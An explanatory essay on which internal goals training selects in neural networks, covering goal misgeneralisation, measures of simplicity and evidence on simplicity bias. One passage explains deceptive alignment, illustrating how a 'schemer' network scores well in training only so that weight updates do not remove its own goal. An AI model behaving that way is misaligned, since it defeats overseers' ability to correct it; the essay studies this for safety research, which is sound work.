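# Simple and complex internal goals in neural networks: which ones training selects, and why

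## What does it mean to pursue the same objective through different internal goals?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, developers choose a score, run the network on many examples, and let an algorithm change the weights to improve the score. If the trained network steers towards some outcome, its weights encode that aim in a form nobody chose or wrote by hand, and several different aims could have earned the same score. AI safety researchers want to know which of these aims training tends to produce, because two networks with equal scores can act very differently in a situation that training left out. A common conjecture is that training favours the simplest of these aims.

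The training objective is the loss or reward that the algorithm computes and uses to adjust the network. The intended goal is what the developers want the network to pursue, in training and outside it. An internal goal is whatever inside the network represents an outcome and steers choices towards it. A proxy goal fits the training data about as well as the intended goal but differs from it elsewhere. Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls the training objective the "base objective" and the internal goal the "mesa-objective". "Mesa-objective" is narrower than "internal goal" because it applies only to networks that search through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside them.

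### How training changes the weights

Most training uses some form of gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The algorithm moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. The algorithm then repeats the step with fresh examples, often millions of times.

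In reinforcement learning there is no correct answer to compare with. The network, or policy, gives each available action a probability, acts, and collects reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, set out the standard rule, known as REINFORCE, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

∇R(w) = E[ Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ₋₁) ]

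R is the expected reward, which the algorithm now increases, and E is an average over many runs. π(aₜ | oₜ₋₁) is the probability that the network gives to the action it took at step t, given what it had just observed, and Gₜ is the reward it collected from that step onwards. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Gₜ sets how far they move, so actions followed by a lot of reward become more probable.

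Suppose a mouse is trained in a walled grid. The layout changes every run, but the cheese is always in the top-left corner, and the mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. After enough training, the mouse runs straight there. The network that controls it might have the internal goal "reach the cheese" or "go to the corner". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this illustration, except that the cheese is usually, though not always, in that corner. The formula above contains observations, actions and rewards, which are the same for both networks, but it doesn't contain the goal.

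Hubinger and colleagues put the point as a pair of nested choices. Let θ be the weights and π_θ the policy that they produce:

θ* = argmax E[training objective(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[internal goal(π | θ)]

Training picks the weights whose policy scores best on the training objective. If we suppose that the network optimises perfectly, its policy is the one that scores best on its internal goal. So the internal goal affects selection only through the behaviour it produces.

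However, developers often add a penalty on large weights, which selects very coarsely on the network's internals. Also, the score in the REINFORCE formula depends only on behaviour, but the gradient is taken with respect to the weights, so two networks that currently act identically can receive different updates if their wiring differs. The wiring therefore affects the path training takes until the mouse earns the full reward in every grid. The expected gradient is then zero for both the cheese-seeker and the corner-seeker, so reward no longer pushes either network's weights in any direction.

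More informative data does not always separate networks with different internal goals. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay makes this dependence visible in the data, because the reward arrives when the lamp lights and not when the button is pressed. Yet a network that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight both press as often as they can, so they score the same.

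### Agreement in training and agreement everywhere

When the cheese is in the middle of the grid, the two mice go to different places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such a layout a distinguishing level, meaning that at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there can never penalize a network for following the proxy. The definition is deliberately one-sided because the concern is networks that follow the proxy at the true goal's expense.

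Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a general definition of this ambiguity in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and training as a set of distributions over situations. Training is ambiguous between two utility functions if both have exactly the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. By this definition, training on grids with the cheese always in the corner is ambiguous between "reach the cheese" and "go to the corner". The paper also gives a more realistic example, in which developers train a system to label computer code as correct or incorrect, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" have the same best policy in training. The two goals require different labels when code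 has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to catch.

The definition is strict enough that training is no longer ambiguous if the cheese lies away from the corner in just one grid out of a thousand. Yet a mouse that ignores the cheese still loses at most a thousandth of the achievable reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy counts as good enough in training but fully pursues the proxy after deployment. They do not claim that training will find such a policy.

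Friedl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about exact ambiguity. They consider a training method that may output any network that is optimal on the training distributions. If training is ambiguous between the training objective and a goal that diverges sharply from it elsewhere, the method may output a network that competently pursues the divergent goal in new situations, which is goal misgeneralisation. The result follows almost directly from the definitions and depends heavily on the assumption that the method doesn't favour some networks with a perfect score over others.

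Real learning methods probably always prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Whatever causes this preference is the method's inductive bias. Evan Hubinger argued on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that once training behaviour is identical, only inductive bias determines how a network will generalise. The bias can come from a penalty on the weights, from an architecture that reuses the same weights in many places, or from gradient descent's small steps, which can miss a good solution surrounded by bad ones. Simplicity bias, a preference for solutions that are simple by some stated measure, is one kind of inductive bias. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expected agents to learn proxies instead of the intended goal, partly because proxies use simpler features, but also because some of them offer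 reward more often along the way. An agent that learned a proxy because of the more frequent reward would provide little evidence about simplicity bias.

Two networks can behave identically on every possible input and still differ internally. One mouse might compute its route from its own position to the cheese, and another from the cheese back to itself. One might store the cheese's location in a single place, and another in several redundant copies. Or the internal utility of cheese might be 1 in one network and 2 in the other, without changing any decision. No behavioural test can distinguish the networks in such a pair, and as long as the weights stay fixed, it makes no practical difference which one a developer has. The difference matters during training, because one version may be easier to reach than the other and because later updates will change them differently.

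"Same behaviour, different goal" can describe two situations that are easy to confuse. It is alarming when two networks behave the same only in training. If they behave the same everywhere, saying they have different goals at most describes how they work internally.

### Ways of coming to act on the training objective

The corner-seeking mouse never learned what the reward was for. A network could instead get long and varied training, with cheese all over the grid, until it does as well as possible. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such a network must have taken in the training objective somehow, and they describe three ways this could happen.

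The mouse's internal goal could be the training objective itself. In that case, weight updates have shaped the goal until it matches the objective, and the mouse ranks its moves by whether they lead to cheese. Hubinger and colleagues call this internal alignment.

The internal goal could instead point to the training objective. The network's general model of its world includes a description of what training rewards, and its goal is whatever that description picks out. If a mouse with this kind of goal learned that the reward now came with bread, it would go for bread with no further change to its goal. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) calls this corrigible alignment. The training objective may itself be a poor statement of what the developers intended.

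Or the network could pursue the objective as a means to a different goal. It has the same description of what training rewards, but it scores well because a low score would bring weight updates that remove its goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment (later writers call such a model a schemer) and illustrate it with a three-by-three grid. Training rewards reaching corner A, while the network's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs, and the weights can change only after each of the first two. If the network goes to B on the first run, the update replaces its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the other three. Going to A first serves the network's goal better only because they assume that the network knows all these facts and that its goal extends over all five runs.

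The network scores perfectly in training in all three cases, but the cases differ in where it stores information about the objective. With internal alignment, weight updates put that information in the goal itself. In the other two, the information is in the network's model of the world and may have come from its inputs. Finding a description of the training objective inside a network would therefore tell researchers little about its goal, because a network whose goal points to the objective and one that merely exploits the objective would both contain such a description.

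The scheme also assumes that the network has a goal to classify. A network might instead be a collection of habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, that serve no single outcome. A mouse could do very well in training by following the rules "go left where the way is open, otherwise up" and "step onto cheese when it is next to you", plus a few rules for getting round walls. Early in training, the policy in Elliott and colleagues' cheese grid moved up and left with equal probability, which is close to the first of these habits. Hubinger and colleagues thought that habits would often be the better option. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and for many models of the time it seemed more efficient to let training tune a set of rules than to build a network that searches. They compare such networks to plants, which carry out behaviour that evolution selected but do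 not aim at anything themselves.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for the mixed picture. It studies a network that controls a mouse in a maze, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in or near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance between the mouse, the cheese and the corner predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. However, the gain in accuracy is modest, and a habit of going to cheese when it is nearby would fit the same numbers. The distinction between context-dependent goals and habits is also partly a matter of wording.

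### What would count as evidence of an internal goal

The obvious way to tell candidate goals apart is to put the network in situations where they call for different actions. Langosco and colleagues formalised this test by asking whether a network's path through a new environment is more probable if it came from an "agent" optimising some reward function or from a "device" following a fixed rule. If the agent hypothesis fits better, the same calculation gives a probability for each reward function the agent might be optimising. The results depend on which reward functions and devices the researcher included, and on how likely each seemed beforehand. An agent that always ran to the right-hand end of a video-game level could have been heading right or heading for the wall there, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation.

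Another behavioural sign is coherence in choices that an agent was never trained to make. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, one target at a time. They then offered the agents all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair. If an agent's choices are coherent, a single score per object should predict which of two it reaches more often. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the remaining pairs correctly about 90% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Training did not require this coherence, and it is good evidence that the agents carry something stable into new situations. I would not read it as proof that they represent an outcome, since being drawn more strongly to some shapes and colours than to others would produce the same ranking.

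Even good behavioural tests give limited evidence of a network's goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that there is still no established method for attributing goals to these agents. A network that lacks the skill to reach an outcome may look the same as one that lacks the goal. A network may also behave well as a means to some other goal. In their experiments, a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through text-based grids to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if the goal square guided its moves. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The model seems to have a habit of collecting keys while also pursuing the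 assigned goal.

Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). With these they recovered a rough map of the positions of the agent and the goal. A probe can show that the activations contain this information, but to show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect.

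In the network controlling their maze-solving mouse, Mini and colleagues found that the activations of 11 of the 128 channels at one layer tracked the position of the cheese. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. When they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Moving the actual cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

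In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter standard to a language model that writes code. They require an internal goal to form before the action begins, allow different means in different settings, and last throughout the action. In a model with 64 layers, they found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier parts of the text to later ones, whose output encodes the next step of a programming task. When they copied that output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same step in C++ about nine times out of ten. The encoding also lasted while the model wrote the step, though apparently because the model kept recomputing it from the instructions.

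Sen Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that whether this amounts to having a goal depends on the philosophical account of goals one starts from. The encoding does not qualify under accounts that require a single state that the agent maintains until it succeeds, but it does under accounts that require only that an explicit representation of the goal be present whenever it causes behaviour. Because the prompt spelled out these sub-goals, the experiments show how a model represents an assigned goal. They are much weaker evidence about any lasting goal that training might have left in the weights, which limits what they can show about the goals training selects.

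Many networks may have no internal goal in the sense that the question assumes. Hubinger and colleagues stressed that whether a system optimises for anything depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without aiming to, and any object can be described as maximising the objective of behaving exactly as it does. They also conceded that nobody had a general and precise definition of an optimiser to test networks against. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by what a policy does, so the policy need only behave as if it pursued the proxy. Under that definition, one can ask which behaviour training favours without examining the network's internals. An argument that one goal takes fewer bits to store than another does require the network to store a goal.

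## In what sense is one internal goal simpler than another?

Researchers who call one internal goal simpler than another may mean that it takes fewer bits to write down, that more settings of the network's weights implement it, that it takes less training to learn, that it uses smaller weights or circuits, or that it takes less computation to act on. These measures often rank goals the same way, but not always, so what it means to say that training tends to produce simple goals depends on the measure.

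### Description length, with twelve objects

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language. Its best-known form is Kolmogorov complexity, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then halts. No general method can compute this length, so researchers look for short programs and treat their lengths as upper bounds. Description length is easy to calculate when the goals come from a small, fixed list, because picking one of N options with codes of equal length takes log₂ N bits.

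Suppose an agent is in a room with 12 objects, one for each combination of colour (red, green, blue) and shape (cross, circle, square, star).

| Kind of goal | Example | Number of options | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | any cross | 7 | 2.8 |
| One object | the red cross | 12 | 3.6 |
| Any set of objects | the red cross, the green star and the blue circle | 4,096 | 12 |

The seven features are the three colours and four shapes. Specifying "the red cross" takes as many bits as specifying a colour and then a shape, since log₂ 3 + log₂ 4 = log₂ 12. Specifying an arbitrary set takes a yes or no for each of the 12 objects. The table leaves out the bits needed to specify the kind of goal, but if all three kinds take the same number of bits to specify, this adds the same 1.6 bits to every row.

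Now suppose that training rewards the agent for reaching the red cross and never includes another object. "Any cross", "any red object" and "the red cross" all fit this training, as does every other set of objects that contains the red cross, 2,048 sets in all. A preference for short descriptions would rule out nearly all of these. It would favour the two single-feature goals equally, and each over "the red cross" by only 0.8 bits.

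The ranking also depends on the language. If a language had a single word for the scattered set in the last row, that set's description could be as short as the one for "any cross". Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most some constant, which theorists usually ignore, but a constant of ten bits would be enough to reverse every comparison in the table. For this reason, Joe Carlsmith doubts in his report *Scheming AIs* that we can safely ignore the choice of language when comparing goals.

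### Parameter volume and the local learning coefficient

Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour. The second measure of simplicity is the share of all possible settings that implement a given solution. On this measure, a goal is simple if a network can pursue it without very precise weights. For the cheese-seeking and corner-seeking mice, this predicts that training tends to produce whichever goal works across the wider range of weights.

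The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies this idea to the neighbourhood of one trained network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a local minimum, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. They then let the loss rise by a small tolerance ε and ask what volume of nearby weight settings, V(ε), stays within it. As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, and in the simplest case it follows a power law:

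V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Halving the tolerance divides the volume of good-enough weights by 2^λ, so specifying weights that are still good enough takes about λ more bits. A solution with a lower LLC is simpler in the sense that it needs fewer of these extra bits.

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two networks of two weights each. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the minimum is at the bottom of a round bowl and λ is 1. Dividing the tolerance by 100 also divides the area by 100. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so flat valleys run out from the minimum. Here λ is 1/4, and the same cut in tolerance leaves about a third of the area.

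The LLC is the rate at which the volume shrinks, so two solutions with the same LLC can have very different volumes. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a method for estimating the local volume itself. The method also works for networks far from a minimum.

Volume and description length coincide if one picks the right language for the descriptions. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) use a code in which a solution that fills a larger part of the weight space gets a shorter description. A solution that fills 1/1,024 of the space takes 10 bits to describe. They also tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher estimated local learning coefficients (LLCs) were generally harder to compress. When compression stored each weight with fewer bits,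 the relationship was linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true LLC of models this large, so the result is mainly evidence that two imperfect measurements agree.

Description length can disagree badly with volume when it is measured in an ordinary programming language. The function FIRST returns the first bit of a string, and PARITY returns whether the string has an even number of 1s. Each takes one line of code. But *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for long enough strings, the parameter settings that compute either function have zero volume in an idealised transformer of fixed size, the transformer being the architecture behind most language models. The transformers trained in the paper did reliably learn MAJORITY, which returns whether a string has more 1s than 0s and is no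 shorter to state.

The difference lies in how the functions respond to small changes in the input. For most long strings, flipping any single bit leaves the answer to MAJORITY unchanged. For FIRST and PARITY, every string has at least one bit that changes the answer when flipped, and transformers with random weights almost never compute functions like that. This depends on the architecture. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that PARITY takes up a significant share of the weight space of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time.

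### Training cost, weight size and running time

A third measure of a goal's simplicity is how many examples or training steps a network needs to learn it. The goal that needs less training should form first. This measure can also be expressed in bits. The network predicts each example before training on it, and encoding the correct answer then takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the network gave that answer. The total over all examples is the prequential code length, which is low for a network that learns quickly. Finzi and colleagues subtract the number of bits needed to encode the data at the network's final loss, and use the remainder to estimate how much structure the network has absorbed. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) builds on the same code, and notes that earlier work left it unclear how to measure the description length of a trained network directly.

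The amount of training needed to learn a goal depends on the training environments as well as the goal. A mouse may take a long time to learn to seek cheese, however simple that goal is, because only a few grids have cheese away from the corner.

The fourth measure is the size of the weights or circuits that the goal requires. Weight norm is usually the sum of the squared weights, or its square root, and a penalty on it favours goals that a network can implement with small weights. Circuit size is the number of units or parameters that a computation uses. Carlsmith often prefers a parameter count to the length of a rewritten program because a network has a limited number of parameters, and those that one computation frees up can be used for another. But norm and circuit size can conflict. Nine parallel weights of 1/3 have the same combined effect as a single weight of 3, but they add 1 to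 the sum of squares instead of 9.

Small weights can also take more bits to write down than large ones. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) give the example of 0.02234, which is smaller than 0.1 but takes more bits because it is 1,117/50,000 as a fraction, while 0.1 is 1/10. They seeded an evolutionary search with small networks that already solved language tasks perfectly. In one task, which involved correctly matched brackets, the perfect network took 113 bits to describe. When the search penalised description length, it kept a network of the same length. When it penalised squared weights, it produced a network of 1,140 bits, whose loss on test data was 10.7% above the best possible. Gradient descent with weight penalties also moved away from perfect solutions, but Abudy and colleagues couldn't compare it with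 gradient descent on description length, which has no usable gradient. These networks were tiny, and small weights and short descriptions may conflict less often in large models.

Running time, the fifth measure, is the amount of computation needed to choose an action. It often conflicts with description length. A program of a few lines could find cheese in a walled grid by trying every sequence of 20 moves, but with four choices for each move, it would have to try about a trillion sequences. A table listing the best move for each position of the mouse and the cheese would need only one lookup, but for a 13-by-13 grid it would have over 28,000 entries, and each arrangement of walls would need a new table. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation before each move, so running time favours tables and habits over long searches.

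Finzi and colleagues found this trade-off in transformers they trained to predict how a row of cells would look after a short, fixed rule had updated it several times. Some of the models wrote out the intermediate rows, so they could apply the rule repeatedly, which takes a short program but a lot of computation. The others had to predict the final row directly and apparently learned more and more shortcuts about how patterns in the row move and collide. The direct models did better with little computation, but above a certain threshold the step-by-step models did better and the estimated description length fell abruptly, probably because these models had found the short solution. Finzi and colleagues think such a drop would be uncommon with natural data, where they expect more computation to reveal more structure.

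### What the network already represents

The bit counts in the 12-object table assume that the network already has a detector for each of the seven features. The goal "any cross" then needs only a pointer to the cross detector, which takes 2.8 bits. If the network has no cross detector, the goal has to include one. If that detector is a 3-by-3 grid of 8-bit weights, it adds 72 bits, so "any cross" takes about 75 bits in total. "Any red object" might still take only 2.8 bits, because images often reach a network with red, green and blue already separated. So two goals with the same bit count in the table can have very different bit counts for a particular network.

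The formal version of this idea is conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Here x is the goal and y is everything the network already represents.

The length of a pointer depends on how many concepts there are to choose from, not necessarily on how complicated each one is. A pointer to one of a million concepts needs at most 20 bits. Representing honesty might take many parameters, but a language model needs some concept of honesty to predict what people write, whether or not honesty is its goal. A complex goal can therefore take little extra information to specify in a model that already has the relevant concepts. Carlsmith applies this idea to the goals of schemers. However, real networks may not store concepts in anything like a numbered list, and some concepts may be easier to turn into goals than others.

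The best evidence that existing representations make complex things short to specify comes from research on tasks rather than goals. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use a trained model's weights. One of their tests was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Without any adaptation, their three pre-trained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The smaller Olmo3-7B reached 67.6% with the best program they found, but only 1.1% when they replaced its trained weights with random ones.

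In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to get an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on the same problems by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

All these figures are upper bounds, since shorter programs or smaller updates may exist. Nobody has measured the full saving, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves the problems without a trained model. A goal is also different from a task, but if a few hundred bytes are enough to get a model to do skilled mathematics, it seems plausible that a similar amount could direct it towards a concept it already has.

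### Simple goals in complex networks

A network that pursues a goal also needs a model of the world and some way of choosing actions. Carlsmith describes a toy analysis by Evan Hubinger that adds up the complexity of these parts:

complexity of the network ≈ world model + optimisation procedure + goal

Hubinger assumes that the first two terms are the same for every network being compared, so only the goal affects the comparison. Carlsmith questions this assumption because different goals may require different kinds of reasoning. A goal that takes a few bits fewer to specify could require thousands more bits for the reasoning needed to achieve it.

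A simple goal may need a complex policy because the environment is complicated. Playing chess well is hard, for example, even though checkmate is easy to define. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the trained networks are large. With unlimited computation, a short program could play perfectly by searching through every continuation. A network that has to move within a reasonable time needs a large store of learned patterns to make up for the search it can't do.

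A complex goal can also go with a simple policy. Suppose an agent's goal is to collect the scattered set of objects listed in the table, which takes 12 bits to specify, but in training those objects are always at the right-hand end of a corridor with nothing else in the way. The agent can get a perfect score by always going right. A network could do this without storing any goal, so a preference for simple networks would favour it over a network that stores even the simplest goal in the table.

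## Why do simple solutions occupy more of the space of possible networks?

One way to study a network's inductive bias without training is to fix an architecture, repeatedly draw all the weights at random, and record which function the network computes each time. Some functions come up more often than others because more settings of the weights produce them. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function it produces. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, but developers care about the resulting function. If most settings of the weights produce simple functions, training could tend towards simple functions even if gradient descent itself had no bias towards them.

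### What networks with random weights compute

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports this experiment on a very small network. The network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two hidden layers of 40 units, and outputs 0 or 1. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a function can be written as a string of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such strings. The network can express almost all of these functions. If they were all equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

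Some functions came up repeatedly. The probabilities closely followed a law in which the second most common function is half as likely as the most common, the third a third as likely, and so on. Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, while the average over all functions is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, since a sample of ten billion can directly show only about ten orders of magnitude.

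The common functions were all simple by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is roughly the number of new patterns in the string of answers. More probable functions also tended to be simpler by other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

A bound from algorithmic information theory links the two quantities:

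P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f. K(f) is an approximation to the function's Kolmogorov complexity, such as its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The constants a and b depend on the parameter-function map but not on f. The constant a sets how steeply the limit on P(f) falls with each extra bit of complexity, and b raises or lowers the limit for all functions alike. If a is 1, ten extra bits lower the highest possible probability by a factor of 1,024.

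The bound holds because a common function has a short description. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the random weights can work out each function's probability, then encode f in about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, as in the volume-based code described earlier. The architecture and these bits together specify f, so if the architecture has a short description, K(f) can't be much more than log₂(1/P(f)). Rearranging this gives the bound with a equal to 1, where b covers the bits needed to describe the architecture.

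However, this is only an upper bound, so it rules out complex functions being common without showing that simple ones are. An architecture that produced all 2¹²⁸ functions equally often would also satisfy the bound, because any function can be described by listing its 128 answers. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical argument shows only that a biased map will follow this pattern, and does not prove that any map is biased. A simple function can also be much rarer than the bound allows, as PARITY is in an idealised transformer. The evidence that networks favour simple functions therefore comes mainly from experiments like the one with seven inputs.

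The larger networks in the 2018 paper gave similar results. The researchers estimated how likely a convolutional network, a type designed for images, was to produce different labellings of 1,000 photographs. Labellings were more likely when fewer photographs were close to a boundary between the two labels.

### Complex functions are rare but numerous

Each extra bit of description length doubles the number of possible descriptions, so there are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. A network with random weights could therefore be far more likely to compute one particular simple function than one particular complex one, and still be very likely to compute some complex function.

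Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that, in ordinary networks, the growth in the number of functions with complexity roughly cancels the fall in each function's probability. There are about 1,024 times as many functions with ten more bits of complexity, but if P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), each is 1,024 times less likely. Simple and complex functions are then about equally common overall. If P(f) were instead proportional to 2^(−K/2), each of the more complex functions would be only 32 times less likely, so as a group they would be 32 times more common.

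To test whether this bias matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues varied its strength in networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function, to their total input. Spreading the initial weights more widely makes such a network's output more erratic and weakens its bias towards simple functions. The researchers trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations of a function with seven binary inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and choosing among them at random would do no better than chance on the test half.

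With a narrow spread of initial weights, the trained networks most often found a function simpler than the target. With weights spread eight times as widely, they usually found a function more complex than the target, and they did much worse on simple targets. By the paper's estimate, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function in these networks, but this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions. Counting arguments about goals face the same difficulty, because a simple goal can be more probable than any given complex goal but less probable than all the complex goals together.

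The experiment also shows that simplicity bias depends on the activation function, the function each unit applies to its input. With ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, spreading the weights more widely barely changed the bias.

Other parts of the architecture matter too. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, measured their effect with a method from earlier work by Teney and colleagues (2024). They gave networks with random weights 90,000 inputs from a two-dimensional grid and split the resulting pattern of outputs into waves of different frequencies. A function whose output changes slowly across the grid consists mostly of low frequencies. The complexity of a function f is its average frequency:

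c(f) = Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k)

Here k is a frequency and f̃(k) is the strength of the wave at that frequency. The simplicity score of an architecture is the average of 1/c(f) over many random settings of the weights. Two common components raised the score: residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network on a consistent scale. Using both raised it further.

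Lee and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train agents to control simulated bodies. As they increased the number of parameters from 0.1 million to 17 million, agents with a standard architecture got worse, while those with SimBa, their high-scoring architecture, got better. Simplicity alone probably doesn't explain this, because SimBa's components also make training more stable. The score also describes networks before training, and Lee and colleagues rely on earlier studies to claim that it predicts what networks learn.

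The architecture could therefore affect which of the two mouse policies has the larger volume. A corner-seeker makes the same moves wherever the cheese is, so an architecture biased towards outputs that change little with the input may favour it. An architecture with a weaker bias of this kind might favour the corner-seeker less, even with identical training.

### Does gradient descent find functions in proportion to their volume?

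Nobody trains a large network by drawing weights at random until one setting happens to fit the data. But suppose someone did, and kept only the networks that got every training example right. The probability that one of these networks computes f would be

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for every function f that fits the training set S, and zero for every other function. P(S) is the combined probability of all the functions that fit. This is a form of Bayesian inference, in which the prior describes networks before they see data and the posterior describes those that remain afterwards.

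Since P(S) is the same for every function, the data rule some functions out but leave the ratios between the others unchanged. If corner-seeking policies were a thousand times more common than cheese-seeking ones among random networks, they would still be a thousand times more common among those that passed training with the cheese always in the corner.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether training produces similar probabilities in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent, in which each step uses a random batch of examples. In their main experiment, they trained a network to tell odd from even on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, stopping as soon as it got them all right. They then recorded how it labelled 100 new images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, and they counted each as a different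 function. They repeated this a million times, starting from new random weights each time.

The Bayesian probabilities come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers. It only approximates real networks, but apparently does so well. When Valle Pérez and colleagues compared it with random networks on ten images, the probabilities agreed closely.

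SGD and the Bayesian method mostly found the same functions. A few tens of functions, out of 10³⁰, accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for a given function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues also found strong, though sometimes looser, agreement for images of clothing, film reviews, ionosphere measurements and several variants of SGD. They conclude that most of the inductive bias is present before training rather than coming from SGD.

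The agreement was approximate. The networks trained with SGD misclassified 1.88% of the new images on average, compared with 1.61% for the Bayesian method, and changing the batch size or the variant of SGD altered the probabilities slightly. The researchers also couldn't measure how often SGD finds very improbable functions, because these never turned up in a million runs.

A more serious limitation for the question of internal goals is that the 100 new images came from the same data set as the training images. Two networks that have different goals but behave the same way in training would probably also behave the same way on new examples of the same kind, just as the two mice do in any new grid with the cheese in the corner. The comparison is therefore good evidence that volume predicts a network's occasional mistakes on familiar kinds of input, but much weaker evidence about what a network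 will do on a distinguishing level.

These networks were also small and did not learn from reward. Mingard and colleagues (2025) say that SGD probably adds useful biases of its own, and that much of the progress in systems such as GPT-4 likely comes from such biases.

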